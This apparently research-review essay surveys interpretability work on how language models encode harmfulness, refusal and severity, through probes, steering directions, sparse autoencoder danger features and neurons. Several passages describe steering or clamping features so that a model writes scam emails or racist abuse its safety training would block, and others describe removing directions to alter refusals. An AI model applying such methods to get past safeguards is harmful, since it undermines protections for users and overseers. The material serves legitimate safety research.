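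Zhao and colleagues had a model judge whether requests were harmful, answering "Certainly" if they were and "No" if they were not. When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Steering against the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, and that the refusal direction mainly makes it produce words of refusal.

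The evidence about the harmfulness direction is more convincing. The direction turned "No" into "Certainly", which it should not have done if it only encouraged refusal. It also made the models refuse ordinary harmless requests, so it should not be a direction that only encourages agreement. A change in the models' judgement of harm explains both results.

The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" can be either a judgement or a refusal. After steering, the answer about the cake might have stayed at "No" because the model still judged the request harmless, or because the direction makes negative words more likely regardless of the model's judgement. When a reader of their forum post asked what counted as a refusal in this test, Zhao and colleagues replied that they had counted "No" answers. They added that without the forced choice, a model steered along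 the refusal direction might sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like "No".

The harm and refusal directions also differ in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. However, the similarity depends on the layer. Like Zhao and colleagues, Chua and colleagues took the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction after the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the two peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28. A harm reading at layer 12 is therefore likely to pick up much more of the refusal signal than one at layer 25, even at the correct token.

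### One direction per recipe

Zhao and colleagues worked with a handful of chat models. Llorente-Saguer's April 2026 study tested how widely a harm direction can be found, using 12 small models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family was tested in three versions: the base model before chat training, the chat model, and a chat model modified so that it no longer refuses. The main results used max-pooling on the request without a chat template, because base models don't have one.

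Each direction came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.975 across the 12 models, and the tuned direction had 0.982. The mean difference stopped improving at about 50 prompts per group. A random direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 when its sign was chosen to fit the data, which suggests that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways.

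The tuned direction also worked on prompts from datasets not used to fit it. It distinguished harmful requests in two other benchmarks from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.96–0.98, including when the harmless requests were written to sound harmful. In the versions that no longer refuse, the AUROC was within 0.01 of the chat models', which supports the view that the direction does not just predict refusal. The AUROC stayed at 0.98–0.99 in larger Qwen3.5 models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

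These results suggest that the harm direction is stable as long as the extraction method stays the same. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods on the four chat models, using the same templated prompts and the same layer. One max-pooled over the tokens, and the other read only the last token of the whole prompt. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.3. Random directions in these models were about 88 degrees from the harm direction, so the directions from the two methods are related, but only weakly.

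Even so, each direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9 when applied to activations from the other recipe. This is possible because the groups are far apart in a space of roughly a thousand or more dimensions. A direction 73 degrees away from the line between the groups' averages still captures about 30% of the distance between them. That is enough to separate the groups if requests with the same label vary little along that direction.

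Llorente-Saguer then deleted the last-token direction from the recorded activations and fitted a new direction to what remained. The AUROC fell by 0.19–0.40 with last-token readings but changed by at most 0.02 with max-pooled readings, so the max-pooled signal hardly depended on the deleted direction. But the signal was fairly concentrated within a single recipe. Deleting the max-pooled direction for bare requests and refitting under the same recipe left an average AUROC of only 0.60.

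Some of the 73 degrees may be the difference between harm and refusal, so the angle doesn't establish that models have several independent harm directions. Zhao and colleagues found refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, and Llorente-Saguer calculates the direction there in the same way that Arditi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two methods capture one underlying feature or two. Comparing max-pooling with the last token of the instruction would be more informative, since both should reflect harm.

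The same overlap explains a result that seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. In the four chat models, the last token of the whole prompt separated harmful from harmless requests better than the last token of the bare request (average AUROC 0.993 against 0.972). If a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in a test and answers nearly all the harmless ones, a signal that tracked only refusal would score almost perfectly. The last token of the bare request has an advantage when the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one, and a benchmark of blunt requests contains few such cases.

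"The harm direction" therefore means the direction that one method finds in one version of one model. Chat training alone can change it. In Gemma-3, the directions before and after chat training were 73 degrees apart. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, the chat model's own direction detected 75% of harmful prompts, and the base model's direction only 18%. In the other three model families, the direction moved by 17 to 39 degrees, and the base model's direction still worked nearly as well as the chat model's own.

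If readings along one direction don't rise with severity, readings along another still might. But a researcher who tries dozens of combinations of token, layer and pooling may find one that rises by chance, so it is safer to choose the combination before looking at any requests ordered by severity. With max-pooling, adding words to a request can raise the maximum of an entry but never lower it, so a longer request may get a different reading just because it has more tokens.

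### What yes-or-no labels leave out

These studies fitted and scored their harm directions on yes-or-no labels, so their accuracy doesn't show that the harm readings are graded by severity. Shuffling the readings among the harmful requests, so that a prank had the reading of a massacre, would not change the AUROC. Shuffling the activation vectors among those requests would not change their average, so the mean-difference direction would also stay the same.

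Zhao and colleagues write that a model may recognise the correct "level of harmfulness" in a request, but they measured this by which of two clusters the request was closer to. Their reply-inversion test also allows only two answers. It shows that steering can change whether the model treats a request as harmful, but not whether stronger steering makes the model treat the request as more severe.

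The harmful prompts with low readings would be a good place to look for gradation. Across the 12 models, the mean-difference direction missed about 29% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. If the missed prompts were mostly the mildest, that would be a first sign of a severity scale. They might instead have unusual wording or be on topics that AdvBench rarely covers. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation labels every harmful prompt only as harmful, so its scores can't distinguish these explanations.

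## Comparing severity across kinds of harm

A model can rank a fraud request against a weapons request only if it places both on one scale. Qwen2.5-32B seems to have such a scale when asked to compare harms. Jaipersaud and Creager had it compare harms from six categories, including deception, coercion and sabotage, with three intended levels of severity in each. They added four reference outcomes, ranging from a ten-minute wait for an online service to a hundred deaths. About nine in ten of the possible pairs crossed categories, yet a single number per harm predicted nearly all the choices. Those numbers also explained 56% of the variation in whether Qwen would commit a harm to protect a goal, and allowing a separate correction for each category raised this only to 59%.

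These results come from asking models direct questions. Most of the evidence from activations is geometric, in which researchers find a direction for each kind of harm and measure how much the directions overlap.

### One direction behind 55 probes

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained the 55 probes mentioned earlier, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The harms came from CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, each with five subcategories. They trained each probe to distinguish ten questions about one narrow harm, such as employment scams or weapons, from ten harmless Alpaca instructions. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data.

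To see how much the probes shared, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' combined squared length, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. With singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …, the first direction's share is

*σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σ*₅₅²)

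The share was at least 95% in every layer but one. Roughly this share would be expected if each vector were the sum of a part common to all 55 and a part unique to it that is about a quarter as long. One direction also dominated in Qwen2-7B, though less strongly.

Some information about harm lies outside the dominant direction. When Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only to about 87%.

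Steering also gave mixed results. Llama responded safely to 89 of 100 harmful prompts without intervention. Steering along the dominant direction raised this to as many as 100 but slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. Removing that direction, or all 55 directions, had almost no effect (91 safe responses in each case). The dominant direction can therefore change Llama's behaviour, but there is little sign that Llama normally depends on it. On a set of adversarial prompts, steering cut the rate of harmful responses from 94% to 50% in Llama but left it at 100% in Qwen.

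The shared direction may also reflect something besides harm. All 55 probes contrasted CatQA questions with Alpaca instructions, so a difference in format between the two collections could make the probes look alike. Shah and colleagues also listed the ten words in a sample of web text that most strongly activated certain probes. The lists for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which have no obvious connection to harm.

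Probes from the same CatQA category did not resemble each other, though they should have if the private parts of the vectors were detectors for broad topics. Shah and colleagues sorted the vectors into clusters and compared these with the 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The index did not exceed 0.07 in any layer. Much of each private part may be noise, since there were only ten questions per harm.

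Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories of harm and found that, in Olmo 3 7B, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, drugs and financial crime lay close to the general harm direction. Discrimination lay further away, and hate speech and privacy further still. These differences lasted to the end of training, although the first stage of chat training brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the rest. However, some of the arrangement was already present before training, when the model's weights were random, so it must partly reflect the words in the prompts.

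Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that the parameters behind one type of harmful response also contribute to other types, although this mechanism is separate from recognising harm. Refusals show a comparable pattern. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for safety refusals are closer to each other than to the directions for refusals due to missing abilities.

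### What remains when the shared part is gone

A better test of category-specific structure compares each category's harmful prompts with their own harmless counterparts. Park, Jeong and colleagues, in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, did this for the 11 CatQA categories in three chat models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built 100 harmful-harmless prompt pairs per category, 20 from each subcategory. One pair matches a request for a plan to grow cannabis illegally in a hidden indoor operation with a request for the same plan for tomatoes. They derived the general harm direction from another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories.

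For each category *c*, the vector *v*_c is the mean difference between its harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the instruction, and *v*_g is the same difference for the pairs drawn from all the categories. The category residual is then

*r*_c = *v*_c − (*v*_c · *ĝ*) *ĝ*, where *ĝ* = *v*_g / ‖*v*_g‖

For example, if *ĝ* is (0.6, 0.8) and *v*_c is (5, 10), then *v*_c · *ĝ* is 11, the subtracted part is (6.6, 8.8), and the residual is (−1.6, 1.2). The residual is perpendicular to the general direction, so adding it to a request's activations does not change the general harm reading at that layer.

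Park and colleagues then added each residual to the activations of harmless instructions at every layer and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, using Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion format. The residuals for hate, harassment and violence (a single category) and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect.

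In a separate experiment, they counted how often the residuals made a model refuse harmless instructions that it would otherwise have answered. The models agreed closely on which categories most affected judgements of harm, but less closely on which ones most often caused refusals:

| Models compared | Rank correlation for harm judgements | Rank correlation for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
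| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Within each model, the categories that most affected harm judgements also tended to cause the most refusals (rank correlations of 0.81–0.94), but there were exceptions. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgements by just 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. These percentages fit a test set of 99 instructions, so the refusals would be one instruction against seven. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, though Park and colleagues found the overall pattern again with 100 new instructions. The difference in harm judgements, 60 instructions against 5, is much harder to attribute to chance.

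When Park and colleagues added one of the residuals at a single layer, the activations at later layers usually shifted towards the general harm direction, and by more than when they added random directions orthogonal to it. Later layers seem to turn evidence about a particular kind of harm into a general signal. If so, a common scale might form only gradually, and a reading from an early layer could understate harms for which the model has not yet converted the evidence.

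### Self-harm in four small models

CatQA groups self-harm with weapon making under physical harm, so the category averages can't show how the two compare. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) studies self-harm alone in four chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The inputs are social media posts instead of requests, 400 from one collection and 600 from another, and half of each set is about self-harm.

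They trained a logistic probe and computed the mean-difference direction at every layer. The probes were most accurate in or near the last layer, where their AUROC was 0.70–0.82 on the first collection and 0.92–0.97 on the second. On the first collection, the probes often missed figurative posts about self-harm and wrongly flagged posts that promoted mental health awareness.

To compare models, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros computed Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two groups' average readings divided by the typical spread within a group. Gemma-3-4B had one of the two most accurate probes on both collections but the smallest *d*. On the second collection, its *d* was 1.18, compared with 2.03–2.08 for the other models. If readings are normally distributed, a *d* of 1.18 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, well below the 0.97 of Gemma's probe. The researchers conclude that Gemma's self-harm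 signal is spread over many directions, which a probe can combine but a single mean-difference direction cannot.

If Gemma concentrated fraud in one direction but spread self-harm over many, a reading along one direction would understate the severity of self-harm. The best layer may also differ between harms. In all four models, the self-harm direction changed across layers, and directions from the first and last thirds of the layers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14–0.38. A reading for self-harm at one layer is therefore not comparable with a reading for fraud at another. The posts had yes-or-no labels, so the study can't show whether a passing thought and a definite plan would have different readings.

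### Why a category order is not a severity order

The order of the categories, which agrees across Gemma, Llama and Qwen, would be strange for a shared severity scale. Adult content, which in CatQA includes adult-themed humour, ranks above physical harm, which includes assault and weapon making.

The residuals leave out the quantity most relevant to comparing severity across categories. The formula removes the product *v*_c · *ĝ*, which measures how much further harmful requests in a category lie along the general direction than their harmless counterparts do. If the general direction tracks severity, differences in severity between categories should appear in this product. A weak residual may only mean that the general direction already captures what is harmful about the category, so fraud could have a weak residual because it is a typical harm rather than a mild one.

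Park and colleagues also scaled all the residuals to the same length within each model to make the effects of different categories comparable. The results therefore show the effect of an equally strong push for every category, regardless of its residual's original size. The three models used the same prompts, so they may agree partly because of how the prompts in each pair differ. For example, one hate pair contrasts mocking an ethnic group with celebrating it. This probably adds a good deal of hostility to the residual, and hostility can make a harmless request look harmful regardless of severity.

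Each category also contributed only one average. Park and colleagues computed it after discarding any pair whose harmful prompt the model answered, which would tend to remove the mildest requests. Even an average of *v*_c · *ĝ* would mix the effect of the category with the effect of how severe the requests representing it were.

The way to separate the two is to include several severity levels within each category. The invented readings below show what three kinds of model might produce for two categories with two levels each:

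| What the model represents | Minor fraud | Grave fraud | Minor weapons offence | Grave weapons offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| A separate severity scale for each category | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| One common severity scale | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

A study that compared minor frauds with grave weapons offences would find higher readings for weapons whether the model represented only the category of harm, severity on a separate scale for each category, or severity on one common scale. Testing both minor and grave requests within each category identifies the first case, because the readings would stay level instead of rising with severity. To tell separate scales from a common one, a researcher has to compare a grave request from the category with low readings against a minor request from the category with high readings. For example, a plan to empty thousands of pension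 accounts should score higher than a question about getting a penknife past a festival's bag check, but it would do so only on a common scale.

The comparison needs severity labels that mean the same thing in every category. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, uses ranks. In its example, annotators may reliably place financial loss above minor inconvenience and below bodily harm. But that example ranks whole categories, and losing one's life savings is surely worse than a bruise, so raters should compare individual requests from different categories. A researcher can then take the pairs on which raters agree and calculate how often the worse request has the higher reading, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

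Some existing datasets vary both the category and the severity of harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) contains 44,600 prompts covering 19 categories of harm. Language models wrote most of them, following instructions to cover a range from minor to severe harm. Its three severity levels depend on who suffers and what response the harm requires. Minor harms pass without outside help, moderate ones usually break the law and may seriously harm individuals, and severe ones affect whole groups and require national or international resources. These definitions apply to both fraud and violence, but they seem to classify a single murder as moderate. The published severity labels describe prompts together with their answers, so the prompts alone would need new ratings.

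In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 dialogues in five harm categories and labelled each for severity on a separate five-level scale. Dialogues are less convenient than single requests because they differ in length and in how many turns contain the harm.

The same level can represent different severity in different categories, even when every category has the same number of levels. In Jaipersaud and Creager's list, the highest level for leaking information is handing a company's model weights to an outsider, while the highest level for withholding help is cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Raters can compare harms across categories by judging each against the same reference outcomes, which include losing a month's income and suffering a life-threatening injury.

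## Finding danger and weapons features with sparse autoencoders

A harmfulness direction depends on the harmful and harmless examples that researchers choose. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such examples, so it might find a severity signal that nobody thought to look for, such as a feature that becomes more active as the number of people who could die increases. Its features might instead separate harms only by topic.

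### How an autoencoder learns its features

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized chat model from the company Anthropic. In their design, feature *i* has the activation

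*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

and the rebuilt vector is

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to detect the feature, *d*ᵢ is the direction the decoder adds back, and *b*ᵢ and *c* are constants. A feature is either off, at zero, or on by some positive amount. Training adjusts all these values to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

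The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activation, which pushes the network to use few features at once, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The missing variance, up to 35%, could contain part of a severity signal.

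The penalty causes the shrinkage that Barez and colleagues describe. Suppose an activation contains only one feature, in amount *a*, along a direction of length 1. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, an amount of 4 becomes 3.5, while an amount of 0.4 becomes 0 because *f* cannot be negative. Larger amounts keep their order, but the mildest levels of severity could all end up at zero.

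Instead of using a sparsity penalty, some newer autoencoders keep only the *k* most active features at each token. Whether a feature counts as active then depends on what else the model represents there. A weakly active danger feature might be dropped at a token where many other features are strongly active.

### From example texts to a label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. They can also start from a concept and look for its features. Templeton and colleagues ran prompts about a concept through Claude, looked at which features became active, and used contrasting prompts to discard features for syntax or punctuation.

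A label based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues checked this for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each feature. Texts that strongly activated a feature all matched its label well, but the match worsened as activation fell. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for a mechanical part.

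Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example of it the text is. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or the feature's label may be slightly wrong. They also expect very weak activations to mean little.

Activation strength isn't a measure of severity under any of these explanations. If it reflects how central an example is to a concept, an encyclopaedia entry on biological weapons could activate a bioweapons feature more strongly than a cautiously worded request for help making such a weapon. The four features were unrelated to harm, so we can't tell from the ratings whether danger features behave differently.

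A strong activation also doesn't mean that a feature matters much to the answer. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was a useful intermediate step but ranked 70th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a weakly active feature can be important to the answer.

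### Danger features in Claude 3 Sonnet

One of the features Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 was for developing biological weapons. Its top examples discussed changing pathogens to cause more disease and the potential for mass transmission. Another was for scam emails, which they describe as only modestly harmful individually but a problem in large numbers. The two harms differ greatly in severity, but each feature has its own label and direction, and the study does not put their activations on a common scale.

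A third feature is a better candidate for such a scale. It was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, this feature was estimated to contribute more than any other to the word "cannot" in Claude's reply. Its activation could rise with the severity of the harm, or it could turn on equally for anything harmful. Comparing its activation on texts about a stolen credit card and about a murder would begin to test this, but Templeton and colleagues did not report such comparisons.

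They also steered the model by clamping features, or holding them at chosen values while the model runs. Clamping the scam-email feature could make Claude write a scam email, which its safety training would ordinarily prevent. When they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its highest observed value, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. These results show that the features can influence what Claude writes. Showing that they represent degrees of severity would require raising them in smaller steps to see whether moderate values produce moderately severe content.

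Templeton and colleagues come closest to grading harm in a remark about their bias features. The strongest activations were often on blunt racist text, while weaker ones could in some cases correspond to subtler discrimination. However, subtle discrimination is not always less severe. An employer who quietly rejects every applicant from one ethnic group may do more damage than a stranger who shouts a slur.

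Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring much from the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories about killers and liars would be expected to represent killing and lying, and it can represent lying without itself lying. The researchers write that their work doesn't show any of the features to be useful for safety, and they consider it more important to learn when the features activate.

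The size of the dictionary also affects which features exist. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. Rare concepts often had no feature. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

Danger features could split by severity as well as by topic. For example, a theft feature might split into one feature for shoplifting and another for armed robbery, each either on or off. The model would still distinguish the two crimes, but no single feature would be active for both and stronger for armed robbery. If a narrow feature absorbed part of a broad one, the order could even reverse. On the ladder about a colleague's lunch, a general danger feature might rise from a stomach ache to a hospital stay, then fall to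 zero at a mass poisoning because a more specific feature was active instead.

### Features against raw activations as bioweapons classifiers

If autoencoder features capture danger well, they should make good inputs to a classifier. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), with Claude 3 Sonnet and a smaller 18-layer model. They trained logistic classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using either feature activations or raw middle-layer activations. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included more synthetic prompts and a set called "human". Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

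Features had the largest advantage over raw activations on prompts unlike those in training. On a set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The gap was smaller on the untranslated version of the set. The raw-activation classifier labelled one harmless question, about the long-term complications of pneumonia, differently depending on whether it was written in full sentences or text-message shorthand. The feature classifier labelled both versions harmless.

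The advantage wasn't general, since raw activations from Claude did slightly better than features on the "human" set. For both kinds of classifier, max-pooling activations across tokens worked better on the synthetic sets, and using the last token worked better on the "human" set.

Because features have labels, Bricken and colleagues could see what the classifier had learned. One feature that strongly predicted "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. In the first three synthetic sets, it was active on 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had therefore learned an artifact of how the prompts were made. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic sets but barely changed on the "human" set.

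They also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no checks. These were less accurate than the logistic classifiers but easier to read. A simplified tree used three features: one active on mentions of dangerous pathogens, one on how to turn something into an aerosol, and one on how to keep a pathogen viable. All its thresholds were close to zero, so the tree checked only whether each feature was active, not how strongly.

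The tree's training labels were only "harmful" and "harmless", so its training did not require it to use activation strength. Its structure suggests that a model could also represent severity through which features are active together, even if no single feature is graded. For example, a prompt that activates all three features probably describes a more serious plan than one that only mentions a pathogen. Testing this would require prompts with severity labels, which this study did not have.

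### Safe-SAIL's 1,758 features

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a much larger inventory of safety features for the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first had to choose an autoencoder. Labelling every feature in every candidate would have taken too many resources, so they looked for a less demanding way to predict which one would give the most useful features.

They started with 10,000 pairs of queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror. In each pair, a language model had rewritten the original query to remove one sensitive concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. For each feature, they calculated

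freq = (pairs in which the feature is active on the original but not on the rewrite) / (all pairs)

They then counted the features with a freq above 0.25 and, as a second measure, averaged freq over all the features. Each candidate had 20,480 features and read activations at layer 17, either from the residual stream or from the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP is a block of simple units called neurons, and its output is added to the residual stream. The candidates also differed in *k*, the number of features that could be active at once.

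| Activations read from | *k* | Reconstruction error | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features eventually found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

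The candidate with the most accurate reconstructions produced no safety features. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of safety concepts, which occupy a small part of the model's representations. As more features contribute to reconstruction, fewer of them specialise in such a small area. They chose the MLP autoencoder with *k* = 200, which had the most safety features both in the quick test and after full labelling. A researcher who picked an autoencoder for its low reconstruction error might have concluded that Qwen had no danger features.

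The safety features were found using a benchmark with more than 70 categories of risk. A feature qualified for a category if at least three quarters of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it was active on more than a fifth of the queries containing the concept. The low second threshold lets narrow features qualify, such as one for a particular type of adult website.

To label each feature, they divided its activations into levels, sampled texts from every level, and had a reasoning model write an explanation. They then scored the explanation by simulation, in which a model read the explanation and a new text and predicted where the feature would be active. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Predicting activations for every token was expensive, so they split each text into eight segments and had the model predict only "active"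 or "not active" for each. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.8, and the shorter method cost about 55% less.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Average score | Share of explanations scoring above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

Weng and colleagues count explanations that score above 0.2 as interpretable by people, which is a low bar for measuring severity. A label with a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a feature's activation (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Even a perfect score on the segment task would show only that the label predicts whether the feature is active, because the simulating model doesn't predict how strongly it activates.

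The final database has 1,758 features from several layers, 309 of them about pornography. "Safety" here largely means topics a content moderator might flag. In one politics pair, the rewrite replaces a member of a religious sect with a Baptist, and the rest of the query is a request for a programming question.

The texts in one violence pair differ mainly in severity. In the original, a man stabs two workers at a foot spa and police shoot him dead. In the rewrite, he has a physical altercation with the workers and police injure him. A feature whose activation rose with the severity of violence might have an activation of 8 on the original and 3 on the rewrite. But the formula for freq counts only whether a feature is active, so this pair would add nothing to that feature's freq. If the feature behaved this way on every pair, it would be active equally often on originals and rewrites, and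 the three-quarters threshold would exclude it. The method therefore favours features that turn on and off with a topic, and could discard those that track severity.

In one experiment, Weng and colleagues examined activation strength by asking Qwen about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each. One feature's activation was closely related to how often Qwen identified a site as adult. The feature was mostly inactive on ordinary sites and on invented addresses that resembled real ones, but moderately active on some invented addresses that Qwen mistook for adult sites. Activation strength here seems to reflect whether the model recognises something, which agrees with the confidence explanation that Templeton and colleagues proposed.

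A comparison between languages supports the same conclusion. Weng and colleagues gave Qwen a request about selling a child for sex in English and in Hindi. Three features labelled as sexual exploitation and human trafficking had activations of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.42 in English, but 0, 0.18 and 0.34 in Hindi. They conclude that the model understands these concepts poorly in Hindi, so a severity reading taken from the features would underrate the Hindi request, even though the harm is the same.

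### Labels that prove wrong

A feature's label can also be plausible but wrong. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) used published autoencoders with labels to look for features that track pain in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and matched them with controls that each shared one property with pain, such as fear, anger or a harmless bodily sensation. They then made 15 comparisons between kinds of sentence, took the 50 features that differed most in each, and kept the 110 that appeared in at least three of these sets.

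None of the 110 features reliably tracked pain. Many captured someone expressing an emotion, negative feeling in general, or situations involving escape, injury and recovery. Of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one was active, in one or two of the 15 comparisons. None of the seven became active when the sentences began with "I am a human in pain."

A search limited to the labels would have missed a signal that a simple mean difference found. The models did have the information, since they completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain". When Tagliabue and colleagues computed a direction from the average activations, it separated pain from the controls in all 25 models they tested, with an AUROC of 0.91–1.00 on held-out natural-language sentences.

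Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread over features with other labels, lie along a direction that the autoencoder doesn't isolate, or have no distinct representation. They also propose that models might represent "this hurts" along one direction, while individual features describe the source and context. If models represent harm similarly, autoencoder features would mostly describe what kind of harm a request involves, and severity would be easier to find along a general direction. They didn't test this for harm, but their result is a good reason to check a feature labelled "severe harm" against controls before using it.

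### Reading neurons instead

Some of these problems come from training a second network, the autoencoder, to describe the first. A few researchers now propose studying the model's own neurons instead. A neuron's activation determines how much of one fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, and reading that activation involves no reconstruction error or choice of dictionary size.

The field had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are hard for humans to understand because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases.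 Roughly 90% of these cases in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related offshoots.

Other work in November 2026 gave this view partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B added the name "John" both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for an unrelated prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John, so a label based only on a neuron's inputs can miss its effect on the output.

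*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far the sparsity result extends, because it came from one model. Across 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. So a severity signal in a large model could easily involve many neurons at once.

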